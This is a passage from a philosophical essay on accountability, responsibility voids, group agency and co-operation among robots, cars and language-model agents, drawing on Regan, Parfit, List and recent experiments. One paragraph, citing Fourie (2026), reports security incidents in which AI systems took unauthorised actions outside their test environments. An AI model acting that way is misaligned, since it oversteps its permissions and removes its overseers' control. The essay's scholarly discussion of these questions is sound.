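But Chopra and Singh give "autonomy" a weaker meaning than Hooker and Kim do. They consider an agent autonomous because of its social relations with others who can call it to account, whatever it believes or intends, and they don't require free will or a mind. Hooker and Kim could object that a robot that hands over its log hasn't given a reason for anything. A defender of the sociotechnical position can accept this for simple robots, because a principal can give the explanation instead. The principal then answers for a norm the robot broke, as employers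 often do for their employees.

### Accountability without blame

Accountability, for Chopra and Singh, is a relation between two parties. One has the standing to expect certain behaviour from the other and to demand an explanation. Responsibility, in the sense that matters here, is what makes someone deserve praise or blame. Their example of the difference adapts a case from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky:

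1. A lender, Finn, uses an algorithm to assess mortgage applications. The algorithm doesn't use race as a criterion.
2. It nevertheless rejects creditworthy black applicants.
3. The housing regulator calls Finn to account and investigates.
4. The regulator finds that Finn broke no fair-lending norm, could not have known what would happen and wasn't negligent, so it clears Finn of wrongdoing.

Finn was accountable throughout, although it deserved no blame. The regulator can then change the norms to close the loophole and require lenders to report their outcomes every quarter.

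Chopra and Singh distinguish accountability from two things that computer scientists often call by that name. One is traceability, the ability to find out who did what. A hospital is accountable to a patient for a leak of medical records even if nobody can trace the attacker. List, whose work on groups is discussed below, mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to give robots an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. The device would help the hospital explain a blocked wing, but it wouldn't determine who owes the explanation.

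Accountability is also distinct from the penalty for a breach. Suppose a nurse may not give a patient a controlled drug without a prescription, and loses his bonus if he does. If accountability were only the lost bonus, he could give up the bonus and refuse to explain. If the patient's heart has stopped, the nurse may know that nobody will punish him for giving the drug, but he would still have to account for it, and might even be praised.

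### The lost notice

The positions differ most clearly when the policy fails and nobody seems to have done anything wrong. Suppose A and B have different owners and have both used corridor 1 for a month. On Sunday the hospital's facilities office sends a notice telling both to use corridor 2 from Monday. B's copy arrives, but an unforeseeable fault loses A's copy and sends the office a false confirmation of delivery. On Monday, A's program predicts that B will use corridor 1 as usual, while B's program predicts that A will follow the notice. A takes corridor 1, B takes corridor 2, and a patient reaches surgery late.

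The policy position doesn't permit (1,2), but it also doesn't identify anyone who must answer for it. Under the agency position, the robots can't be to blame if they don't respond to reasons. Porters could be, but two porters acting on the same information would each have a good excuse.

Chopra and Singh hold that some principal should be accountable for a questionable outcome even when everybody complied with the norms, but the hospital's norms might not make anyone accountable. If the only norm is "each owner's robot follows the latest notice it has received", both owners complied, and neither owes anyone an explanation for the combined outcome. If the hospital has committed to its patients to keep one corridor free, it owes the explanation. The sociotechnical position therefore needs at least one norm about joint behaviour, addressed to a particular party. The policy supplies the content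 of that norm, but somebody still has to assign the norm to that party.

### Responsibility voids and many hands

Even if the hospital is accountable, there may be nobody to blame. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees wrote about such *responsibility voids* in 2011. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, proposes three conditions that someone must meet before others can fairly hold them responsible:

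- *moral agency*: they can judge what is right or wrong and respond to that judgement;
- *knowledge*: they have, or can reasonably get, the information they need to make that judgement;
- *control*: they can choose between their options.

In a version of the lost-notice case with porters instead of robots, both porters have moral agency, and each controls which corridor he takes. Neither knows, or has any reason to suspect, that the other has different instructions. The clerk who sent the notices also has moral agency and control, but the confirmation misled her. All three fail the knowledge condition, so nobody is responsible and the case is a void. The robots in the original case would probably fail the moral agency condition as well.

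*The problem of many hands*, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980, is different from a void. It arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders can't tell who is responsible, or for how much of it. Suppose one manager had removed a second check on the notices to save money, an engineer had postponed a repair, and a contractor had switched off an alarm. Some of them may well deserve blame, and a careful inquiry might find out who. Better records would help with that inquiry, but when there is a void, they can only confirm it. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), for instance, proposes measures of an agent's intention for use after an autonomous system has caused harm. If those measures worked perfectly in the robots' case, they would show that neither robot was trying to block the wing.

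Genuine voids may be rare. The example of the lost notice needed an unforeseeable fault that also sent a false confirmation, because otherwise someone could blame the clerk for not checking. Most real failures probably involve some careless design.

### Making the designer or operator answer

The simplest proposal is that the people behind the machine should answer for it. According to List, a person can be responsible for what an AI system does by operating it knowingly and willingly, authorising it as an owner or regulator, or designing it. The manipulation argument also moves responsibility from the machine to its designers. In the corridor example, the hospital authorised both robots to use the wing, so it is the obvious candidate for responsibility.

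The best objection is that this can be unfair. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes, argues that an officer who orders the use of autonomous weapons would sometimes be entirely responsible for actions outside the officer's control. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines can't predict what the machines will do and so can't be responsible for it. List doubts that unpredictability alone is a sufficient excuse, and he seems right, because someone who releases an unpredictable machine usually knows that it is unpredictable.

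Sparrow's objection is much stronger against blame than against accountability. The hospital can explain what happened and pay compensation without admitting fault. List suggests *strict liability*, under which owners or operators pay for any harm their system does, even if they were neither careless nor malicious. The food industry already works this way. Strict liability would also encourage owners to buy insurance and make their robots safer.

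It works less well when the harm comes from a combination of robots, because neither owner's robot caused the harm by itself. The hospital could accept liability for such harm when it lets in other people's robots, or it could require both owners to accept liability jointly. An open network may have no single operator who could do either.

Even when a system has a single operator, it may be unclear who is responsible for its actions. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, discusses security incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions outside their test environments. He says that nobody has ascribed the actions either to the companies as a whole or to the developers who set up the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the incidents themselves, so each gave at least a partial account, but nobody settled who was responsible.

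### Treating the group as an agent

Another proposal is that the group itself can be responsible. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit developed a theory of group agency in which a group can have beliefs and goals of its own, and is an agent if it has both and can act on them. List argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to believe that they are agents.

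A group's judgement can also differ from that of every member. Suppose a committee of three will let the robots run only if the sensors, the doors and the map are all safe. The first member thinks the sensors are unsafe, the second thinks the doors are, and the third thinks the map is. Each accepts the other two items, so every item passes by two votes to one. The committee therefore lets the robots run, even though every member believes that something is unsafe. If someone gets hurt, it seems wrong to treat the decision as simply any one member's opinion, although the members could have objected to voting item by item.

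List's example of a real responsibility gap is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company responsible as well might have filled the gap.

List argues that a group must meet the three conditions itself to be responsible. It does not become responsible just because no one else is, since even a hurricane can cause enormous damage without being responsible for it. He thinks well-organised companies can meet the conditions, because they have procedures for judging what is permissible and acting on those judgements. He thinks AI systems could in principle qualify too, and he describes an organisation as an artificial intelligence that runs on people. He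 proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility.

The two robots alone wouldn't qualify. List says cooperation isn't enough for group agency, giving the example of villagers who work together to provide a public good. A and B have even less in common, since they don't share goals or procedures for making decisions. The hospital is a much better candidate, so in practice this proposal often leads back to the operator.

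According to Fourie, Manuel Velasquez made the strongest sustained objection to group agency. He argues that a company's actions always originate in its members. In his view, only individuals have conscious minds in which intentions literally exist, and people speak of a company's intentions only "as if" it had them. If he is right, blaming the ferry company was at best a way of speaking about the people in it. The committee example counts somewhat against this view, because no member held the opinion that the committee acted on. But Velasquez can reply that the members did choose the voting rule and cast the votes.

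Accountability doesn't depend on this dispute. Fourie separates moral agency from *legal agency*, the ability to create, alter or end legal rights and duties by acting. Companies already make contracts and appear in court, whether or not they have intentions in Velasquez's sense. A company can therefore answer for the ferry even if only people can deserve blame for it.

### Whether a group under a policy is one agent

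List relies on explanations of firms and states, but it is harder to tell whether a group of programs has become an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical test based on behaviour. The test is whether a simpler model containing one agent can replace the model of the separate members and still predict what the group will do.

In their framework, a decision-maker is an agent, relative to a goal and a standard of rationality, if its strategy is a rational way of pursuing the goal in every circumstance the model allows. Anything meets this definition if its goal is to be indifferent to every outcome, so a *non-trivial* agent must also behave differently in at least two circumstances. A group counts as one agent only if the simpler model gives the same predictions as the detailed one, both when nobody interferes and after any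 change that the two models have in common, such as a change in the rewards.

A group can pass the test even if no member shares its goal. In one kind of learning program, a *critic* aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will earn, and an *actor* aims to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither aims to maximise the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step case, the pair behaves like a single agent that does.

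They also tested a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. A model that treated each country as one agent predicted how the results would change when citizens' preferences changed. When each country adopted the median vote, the model's errors were 89% smaller than those of a baseline that predicted no change, but when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, they were 9% larger. How a group combines its members' choices therefore affects whether it is useful to call the group an agent.

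Two results from Jørgensen and colleagues apply to the corridors, though they don't discuss policies on joint behaviour. They prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member has a fixed strategy, provided that the simpler model doesn't merge situations that the members' actions depend on. They also give an example that closely resembles the hospital. Suppose corridor 2 is slightly quicker, and the robots share a score of 2 if both take corridor 2, 1 if both take corridor 1, and 0 if they split up.

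| How the robots choose | Do they keep a corridor free? | Do they count as one non-trivial agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Each always takes corridor 1 | Yes | No, because their strategies are fixed |
| Each gives the best response to the other's choice | Yes, once they settle | No, because they may settle on corridor 1 and score only 1 |
| Each picks the corridor that would be best if the other then adapted | Yes | Yes, because they always reach the score of 2, as a single agent would |

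In the second case, neither robot gains by leaving corridor 1 on its own, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both robots would move them out at the same time.

All three pairs follow the hospital's policy, but only the last counts as one agent. A group can therefore follow a policy without being an agent, which supports the claim that people can judge joint behaviour without finding an agent behind it. Group agency is also of limited use in the lost-notice case, because two robots that fail to coordinate are not very likely to pass the test. Even a pair that passed would have shown only goal-directed behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that agency is no more than this, and List would also require the pair to judge right and wrong.

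### Dividing responsibility by causal contribution

People could divide responsibility among all the contributors instead of looking for one responsible party. Brey's structural ethics already suggests something like this. An obvious test is whether the outcome would have changed if one agent had acted differently. In the lost-notice case, moving either robot would have freed a corridor, so A and B would get equal shares.

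The test gives stranger results with more robots. If A and B take corridor 1 and C takes corridor 2, only C could have freed a corridor by moving alone, so C bears all the responsibility. If ten robots split evenly between the corridors, no robot could have freed a corridor by moving alone, so none bears any responsibility.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a more sensitive measure. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other agents that would have had to act differently before that agent's choice alone decided the outcome. With ten robots split equally, the other four in a robot's corridor would have had to move first, so every robot has a degree of 1/5. With three robots, C has a degree of 1, and A and B have 1/2 each. If the owners divided a £1,000 bill in these proportions, C's owner would pay £500 and the others £250 each.

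But suppose C was the only robot that followed the hospital's notice, and the owners of A and B had read it and ignored it. C's owner would still pay the most. The best objection to the proposal is that causal contribution measures how much an agent influenced the outcome, not how badly anyone behaved. The hospital could adjust the shares for fault, but in a genuine void there is no fault to adjust for. Causal shares can still be a reasonable way to divide compensation costs when everyone has agreed to them in advance.

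### Designing practices first

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe argued in 2020 that the debate about whether machines can be moral agents had become confused and had little practical use. They proposed a *normative approach* instead, in which people ask how far they *should* include artificial systems in practices that normally assume moral agency and responsibility. The hospital could then decide who attends a review after a blocked crossing, what the robots must record, who speaks to the patient and who pays, without first deciding whether the robots are moral agents.

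This suits the sociotechnical position well, since Chopra and Singh's norms create such practices. Legal changes can follow the same approach. List cites a 2017 European Parliament report that asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Legislators could do that without believing robots have minds. It might not change much for the patient, though, because a robot could pay compensation only if somebody funded or insured it.

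The main objection is that people can't choose good practices without some view of moral agency. Suppose the hospital considers suspending robot A as a punishment. If A can't understand why it is being suspended, the hospital only loses a useful machine from the wing and punishes no one. But the hospital may owe A a hearing first if it can understand. Behdadi and Munthe can reply that most decisions aren't like this one, and that the hospital can organise its records, reviews and compensation without knowing whether A understands. But blame, apology and punishment depend more directly on what the participants can understand, so the hospital can't postpone the question of agency for every practice.

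## Whether right conduct by each agent secures right conduct of the whole

If every robot and porter did the right thing on every crossing, the hospital might not need a separate standard for the wing. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan found a simple case in which good conduct by each agent isn't enough. He examined act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. This view gives no special weight to the agent's own interests, so selfishness can't explain the failure.

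### Whiff and Poof

Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The numbers show how good the world is overall after they have chosen:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. Since Poof didn't push, Whiff would have reduced the value from 6 to 0 by pushing, so he acted rightly. The same is true of Poof. Both have done what act-utilitarianism requires, yet the result is 4 short of the best. If both had pushed, they would also have acted rightly. Regan calls the theory *indeterminate* because everyone can follow it in more than one way, with results of different value.

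Ignorance isn't the cause either. Sobel (2010), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, points out that Regan deals only with theories on which an agent's obligations depend on its situation and not on its possibly mistaken beliefs. An earlier reply to the policy position was that an ethics for individuals can include a duty to find out what others are doing. Such a duty would help two robots that are about to block the wing, but it doesn't help here, because if Whiff learns that Poof isn't pushing, he has even more reason not to push.

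Many people find it obvious that both should push. Regan agrees, but denies that act-utilitarianism makes it obvious, since the two agents can satisfy the theory without pushing. He considers several attempts to derive the right answer from the theory.

One approach is for each agent to treat the other as equally likely to push or not. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing 3, so both push, but they reach the best outcome only by luck. If the outcome when only Whiff pushes is worth 5 instead of 0, then by the same reasoning Whiff pushes (7.5 against 3) and Poof doesn't (5.5 against 5). They end up with 5, which is worse than if neither had pushed.

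Another proposal is for Whiff and Poof to agree beforehand to push. But each should keep the agreement if the other keeps it and break it if the other breaks it, so they both act rightly if they both break it. An agreement helps only if it changes what they do, and nothing in the theory ensures that it will.

Whiff might also reason that Poof will do the right thing whatever Whiff does, so if Whiff pushes, Poof will push too. This reasoning would be sound if Poof moved second and was certain to respond. But Regan objects that when they move at the same time, the reasoning seems to imply that each choice determines the other.

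Another repair is to assess each act by giving every participant an equal share of the credit for a joint result. Regan tests this with 100 agents, at least 60 of whom must take part to produce a benefit. Anyone who stays out can produce 1 unit alone. If the benefit is worth 110 units and 99 agents are already taking part, the last agent would get credit for 1.1 units by joining. Under this rule the agent should join, although doing so adds nothing to the benefit and loses the 1 unit the agent could produce alone. If the benefit is worth 50 units and 59 agents are taking part, the next agent would get credit for only 0.83 units and so should stay out, although joining would produce all 50. Sharing credit is therefore a poor guide to what each agent should do, even if it may be a fair way to divide a bill afterwards.

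### Regan's general result

Regan then asks what people should want from a theory of this kind. He defines three properties:

- Any agent who follows the theory does the best it can, given how the others behave. Regan calls this *PropAU*.
- If all agents follow the theory, together they produce the best result that any pattern of behaviour could produce. He calls this *PropCOP*.
- Whichever agents follow the theory, be it one, some or all of them, they produce the best result they can as a group, given how the rest behave. He calls this *adaptability*, and it implies the other two.

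He proves that no *exclusively act-oriented* theory can be adaptable, or even have both of the weaker properties. Roughly, such a theory has the form "an agent should do the act which …". In each situation it picks out some of the agent's available acts, and the agent follows the theory exactly when it does one of them, however it came to do so. The button case is enough to show why this form is a problem:

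1. Suppose that an exclusively act-oriented theory has PropAU.
2. If Poof doesn't push, the only act the theory can pick out for Whiff is not pushing, because pushing would produce 0 instead of 6.
3. For the same reason, if Whiff doesn't push, the only act it can pick out for Poof is not pushing.
4. So if neither pushes, both have followed the theory.
5. They have produced 6 when they could have produced 10, so the theory lacks PropCOP.

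The argument assumes only that an agent can always follow the theory by performing some act, no matter how the theory chooses among acts. Regan shows that the standard versions of rule-utilitarianism, which tell people to follow the rules it would be best for everyone to follow, are also exclusively act-oriented. The uncrewed aircraft's ranking of violations is too, since the aircraft complies by choosing one of the least bad plans. A more refined ranking of its own plans would not remove the difficulty.

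### Parfit on collective self-defeat

Some theories fail more badly than act-utilitarianism. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) calls a theory *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, each person's aims under the theory will be worse achieved than if nobody had. Parfit's example is the theory that each person should do what is best for himself, applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police question two suspects separately. If both confess, each gets 10 years, and if both stay silent, each gets 2. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 12. Whatever the other does, a suspect saves himself 2 years by confessing. So if both follow the theory, each serves 8 years more than if neither had.

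A theory can be self-defeating in this way only when it gives different agents different aims. Act-utilitarianism gives them all the same aim. If a group has achieved the best possible result, no member could have improved it by acting differently, so every member has acted rightly. Right conduct by each is therefore necessary for the best result but doesn't guarantee it. For this reason, Parfit agrees with Regan that act-utilitarianism is indeterminate but denies that it is self-defeating.

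The distinction is useful for multi-agent systems because the kind of problem they face depends on who the agents work for. Two robots that serve one hospital can share an aim, but they risk settling on an inferior pattern of behavior. Two courier robots that serve different firms may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they are, better reasoning about their given aims would only lead them more reliably to the bad result.

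Parfit also describes a case in which two agents do more good by both acting wrongly. Each has three options. If both choose option 1, both follow act-utilitarianism and the outcome is third-best. If both choose option 2, the outcome is second-best, but neither acts rightly, because either could have reached one of the best outcomes by switching alone to option 3. Someone who counted right acts would prefer the first pair of choices, although the second does more good.

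### A standard for "we"

In 1984 Parfit concluded that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. In one of his cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other does, neither shooter makes a difference to whether the man dies, but Parfit held that each acts wrongly as a member of a group that together harms him.

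Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) keeps the standard for single acts but adds another for sets of acts, that *we* act rightly only if we produce the best outcome we could. If Whiff and Poof both refrain, each acts rightly, but together they act wrongly. Parfit compares this to the way people who are each weak may be strong together. He insists that it implies nothing about blame, which he thinks attaches only to individuals.

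The added standard is a policy on joint behaviour, and it gives the verdict Regan wanted without a new theory of individual obligation. But Parfit gives it a very small role. He says that only individuals make decisions, and that each should do whatever has the best expected results on the evidence. Whiff and Poof should each predict that the other will aim for 10, because that outcome stands out. He adds that if the standard makes no sense because it treats a group as a moral agent, it isn't needed anyway. The policy position can reject this last step, since it doesn't treat the pair as an agent.

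Relying on what stands out is also riskier for programs than for people. Parfit imagines two rescuers who can't communicate and who save lives only if they make the same choice. One choice saves 9 people and two others save 10 each. He thinks people would choose the 9 because it is the only outcome of its kind. Two programs that each pick at random between the choices that save 10 would match half the time and save 5 people on average.

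Parfit pictures better outcomes as higher ground on a map. On a *slope*, one agent can improve things alone. In a *flat valley*, no one agent can make any difference. On a *lower peak*, anyone who moves alone makes things worse. The hospital can have all three:

| What the robots do | Kind of ground | Does any robot act wrongly by Regan's act-utilitarian test? |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots take different corridors | Slope | Yes, both, because either could have freed a corridor |
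| Ten robots split evenly between the corridors | Flat valley | No |
| Two robots both take corridor 1 when corridor 2 is better | Lower peak | No |

The first row slightly weakens the case for policies, because an individual standard that takes account of the other robot's actual move does detect the original breach, although it puts both robots at fault. The example of the ten robots supports the policy position better, because none of them violates the individual standard.

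### Co-operative utilitarianism

The policy "both push" gets Whiff and Poof 10 only if both follow it. If Poof ignores it and Whiff still does his part, the result is 0, whereas Whiff could have secured 6 by abandoning the policy. A rule that tells each agent to do its part in the ideal pattern therefore has PropCOP but lacks PropAU, which is the opposite of act-utilitarianism's failing.

A defender could reply that a policy is meant only for judging the pair, not for advising Whiff. In that case, three of the four outcomes violate the policy, but Whiff still needs to know what to do when Poof won't co-operate. Better enforcement would solve this by making Poof push. Where nobody can ensure that Poof pushes, Whiff needs a way to find out what kind of agent Poof is.

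Under Regan's remedy, *co-operative utilitarianism*, each agent should first identify the others who are willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences, then do its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group behaves. The essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* gives the example of a Poof who has decided on other grounds not to push. Whiff should establish that Poof isn't available to co-operate and then refrain too, which secures an outcome worth 6. If both are co-operators, they should identify each other and push.

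Co-operative utilitarianism escapes the general result because it requires more than an act. Suppose neither agent pushes and neither has checked whether the other would co-operate. Each has done the best act available given what the other did, but both have failed by the theory's standard because they skipped the check, which would have led them to push.

The idea looks circular because Whiff should co-operate if Poof is co-operating, but Poof is co-operating only if he has identified Whiff as a co-operator, which depends on what Whiff does. Regan reports that Jonathan Harrison dismissed a similar proposal by Roy Harrod as circular or self-contradictory, and he devotes much of his book to arguing that his own idea is neither. Parfit called the theory a partial failure because it can't completely explain how the agents co-operate.

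Regan's definitions count the consequences of the acts that agents choose, but not any further consequences of the procedure for choosing them. If identifying each other used up 5 units, Whiff and Poof would end up with 5, when leaving the buttons alone would have given them 6. Regan acknowledges the omission and thinks it damages his theory only slightly. The omission could matter more for programs that interact with thousands of unfamiliar agents a day.

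Co-operative utilitarianism brings back a form of agency, because its agents have to recognise other agents, judge whether they are willing to co-operate, and reason about a plan for the group. However, none of this obviously needs consciousness or free will. Two robots from the same hospital could do it by exchanging messages, provided that each reliably acts on what it has sent. Robots from unknown couriers are harder to co-operate with, since one could announce that it will co-operate and then take whichever corridor suits it. Whiff then has to decide whom to trust, and it is more plausible that he needs the kind of judgement that defenders of agency have in mind.

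So Regan's result supports the policy position that a standard for individual acts is not enough, and the agency position that a written condition can't replace the agents' reasoning when compliance is uncertain. A hospital that controls all access to its system can rely mostly on the policy, but an open network can't.

### System norms and norms on individual agents

The computer scientists Marek Sergot and Robert Craven distinguish two kinds of norm, which makes such cases easier to describe. A *system norm* expresses the designer's view of which behaviours of the whole system are legal, permitted or desirable. An *agent-specific norm* is meant to guide one agent, and the designer is supposed to build it into that agent somehow.

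The hospital's policy is a system norm. In the lost-notice case, where the hospital told both robots to switch to corridor 2, each robot also had its own norm, to follow the latest notice it had received. Several combinations are possible:

| What happens on Monday | Does each robot keep its own norm? | Is a corridor free? |
|---|---|---|
| Both receive the notice and take corridor 2 | Yes | Yes |
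| A's notice is lost, so A takes corridor 1 and B takes corridor 2 | Yes | No |
| Both receive the notice, ignore it and take corridor 1 | No | Yes |
| Both receive the notice, but only B follows it | Only B does | No |

The second row shows what actually happened, which was that each robot acted blamelessly but their combined conduct was bad. A designer might try to prevent this by choosing better norms for the individual robots, but no pair of fixed lists will match the hospital's policy exactly, because the policy isn't decomposable.

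In the third row the whole is acceptable although both parts are faulty. This could happen often if the robots run the same software. Suppose a bug makes both of them misread the notice on the same 10% of days. An engineer who tests each robot separately finds an error rate of 10%, while someone who watches only the wing finds no problem. If the engineer then repairs only A, the wing gets worse, because the robots now take different corridors on 10% of days.

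Both the engineer and the observer are missing information. Repairing the robots one at a time is dangerous when done by someone who doesn't know that their faults cancel out. But the wing's clean record is also fragile, because a third robot without the bug would block the wing on the same 10% of days. Agent-specific norms therefore remain useful even to someone who cares only about the system norm, since they help predict whether the system will still meet it after a change.

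Keeping the norms apart also helps to identify breaches that an agent can't avoid. Suppose the hospital turns its policy directly into a norm that B must never be in a different corridor from another robot. When A and B move at the same time, B may comply by luck but can't ensure it. If A is already in corridor 1, a third robot is in corridor 2, and B has to cross without waiting, B will break its norm whichever corridor it takes. Penalising B would be pointless, and the sensible response is to rewrite its norm or examine how the other two robots came to be in different corridors.

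### Unwitting collective agency

When A and B take different corridors, it is natural to say that *they* blocked the wing. In *Norms, Action and Agency in Multi-agent Systems*, Sergot (2010) gives a way to say this without ascribing a shared plan to them. His logic resembles the philosopher Ingmar Pörn's 1977 logic for statements of the form "this agent brings it about that ...". Sergot extends his account from single agents to groups and identifies several forms of what he calls "(unwitting) collective agency".

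In logics of this kind, roughly, an agent brings about an outcome if its action guarantees the outcome and the outcome might otherwise not have occurred. A's move into corridor 1 doesn't guarantee a blocked wing, since B might have followed it there, and B's move into corridor 2 doesn't guarantee one either. The two moves together do, so on this test the pair blocked the wing and neither robot did so alone. The test doesn't depend on what the robots knew or wanted.

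Picking out the right group is harder with more robots. Suppose A and C take corridor 1 and B takes corridor 2. The moves of A and B guarantee a blocked wing whatever C does, and so do the moves of B and C, so there are two smallest groups whose moves guarantee the harm. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit used a different test, in which the group that does harm together is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. By that test, B alone blocked the wing.

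The policy position needs only what they agree on. A defender of the agency position can fairly object that "agency" is applied too broadly here, because two falling rocks could jointly block a corridor in the same sense. The term is harmless as long as nobody infers from it that the pair can deserve blame.

### A carmaker's policy read in two ways

A rule can also leave open whether it is a system norm or an agent-specific one. Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, give an example from 2016. Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes-Benz manager, said that if a self-driving car can be sure of saving only one person, it should save the one inside it. The company later retracted this, saying that German law doesn't permit favoring one person over another.

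Naumov and Yew imagine four pedestrians stranded on a four-lane highway. Two self-driving cars, *a* and *b*, are heading for them and can't stop. Each can pull left, go straight, or pull right into a bus (bus *c* for car *a*, bus *d* for car *b*). The table shows who dies. Hitting a bus kills only some of its passengers.

| | *b* pulls left | *b* goes straight | *b* pulls right |
|---|---|---|---|
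| *a* pulls left | Pedestrians | People in *a* and *b* | People in *b* and *d* |
| *a* goes straight | People in *a* and *b* | Pedestrians | People in *b* and *d* |
| *a* pulls right | People in *a* and *c* | People in *a* and *c* | People in *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* |

Stated precisely, the policy lets a car take an action only if the smallest number of people inside the car that the action is guaranteed to kill equals the number of such deaths that the car can't avoid.

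Suppose both cars are Mercedes vehicles and the policy binds each car separately:

1. Car *a* would be certain to kill its own passengers by pulling right, because they die in every column of that row. The policy rules this out.
2. If *a* pulls left, its passengers die only if *b* goes straight. If *a* goes straight, they die only if *b* pulls left. Neither action guarantees their deaths, so the policy permits both.
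3. The same reasoning allows *b* to pull left or go straight.
4. Four combinations remain. Two kill the pedestrians, and two are head-on collisions that kill the people in both cars.

Now suppose the policy binds the cars' joint decision:

1. The cars consider all nine combinations and count the deaths among the people in either car.
2. Only two combinations kill none of them, the one in which both cars pull left and the one in which both go straight.
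3. The policy permits only these two, and the pedestrians die in both.

On the individual reading, both cars can follow a rule meant to protect their passengers and still kill all of them. If each car picked at random between its permitted actions, this would happen half the time. The joint reading prevents this, but its two permitted combinations have the same form as those in the hospital case, so the cars would need a convention or a way to communicate. It also leaves the pedestrians no chance of survival. Making a policy collective therefore makes it more effective at its purpose, but doesn't always improve it overall.

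Even on the individual reading, the policy affects more than the car it binds. If only *a* is a Mercedes, it will never pull right, so the people on bus *c* are safe whatever *b* does. This changes the outcomes *b* can help bring about, even though *b* has no such policy.

Naumov and Yew think von Hugo meant the individual reading, and they build it into their formal model by attaching costs to each agent's own actions. They argue that if the policy applied to groups of cars, a fleet might sacrifice one passenger in one Mercedes to save two in another. That seems to contradict von Hugo's claim that the first priority is to prevent even one such death.

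Their argument works against a joint policy that adds up deaths across cars, but a carmaker could write a policy that doesn't add them up. It could require the cars to avoid all passenger deaths whenever some combination of their actions would do so, and forbid any car to sacrifice its own passengers for those in another. On the highway, this policy would still rule out the head-on collisions. It would give no answer when every combination of actions kills a passenger, and the carmaker would then have to decide whether to let the cars sacrifice one passenger to save another.

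## What experiments with groups of language-model agents show

The two cars on the highway have nine possible combinations of moves, so anyone can work out in advance which ones a policy permits. That isn't possible for a group of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models act on written instructions (the *prompt*), and their behaviour can change in response to each other's messages or choices. Researchers have therefore run experiments to test whether one model's moral behaviour predicts a group's, and whether system-wide rules work where instructions to each agent fail.

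### Moral dilemmas in pairs and threes

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six large language models (LLMs): GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and QwQ. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it would be to break a moral rule for the greater good. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgement. Afterwards each copy gave a final rating in private.

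The groups were more willing than single models to break the rule. The effect came from *personal* dilemmas, where someone harms a person directly, for example by pushing one person to save five. There, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group. If a single model had a 50% chance of rating an action 5 or higher, a member of a group would have about a 64% chance. In *impersonal* dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many, the ratings didn't change significantly. Groups of two and three gave similar results.

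All six models shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and about 5.2 for Gemma 3, though the change for GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three. A hospital that tested one copy of Gemma 3 and then let three copies decide which patients to treat first could get decisions that the test didn't predict.

The evidence that groups shift is much better than the evidence about why. Keshmirian and colleagues used a questionnaire that separates two parts of utilitarian thinking, *impartial beneficence* (equal concern for everyone) and *instrumental harm* (willingness to harm some people to benefit others). For five of the six models, groups accepted instrumental harm significantly more than single models did. They also report that impartial beneficence rose overall, which is hard to reconcile with their negative estimates for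 five of the six models.

The experiment measured the models' stated judgements about pushing someone, which may not match what they would do. The groups also had six rounds of discussion, while the single models had none, so some of the shift may come from longer deliberation rather than the presence of other agents. Finally, three copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three people who reached their views separately.

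### Six agents and a supervisor

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of different models as well as groups of copies of one model. It used six smaller models from different companies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1. The agents rated 90 statements about impartial beneficence and instrumental harm on a seven-point scale. In groups of six, they took turns in a shared chat for four rounds, and the group's answer was the average of its last-round ratings. Models tested alone were also told that they belonged to a group, so the main difference was whether they interacted.

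For most models, a single copy's answers didn't reliably predict those of a group of six copies. Averaging the answers that six different models gave alone didn't reliably predict the mixed group's answers either. The groups tended to move toward the ends of the scale, as if their members had encouraged each other to take stronger positions.

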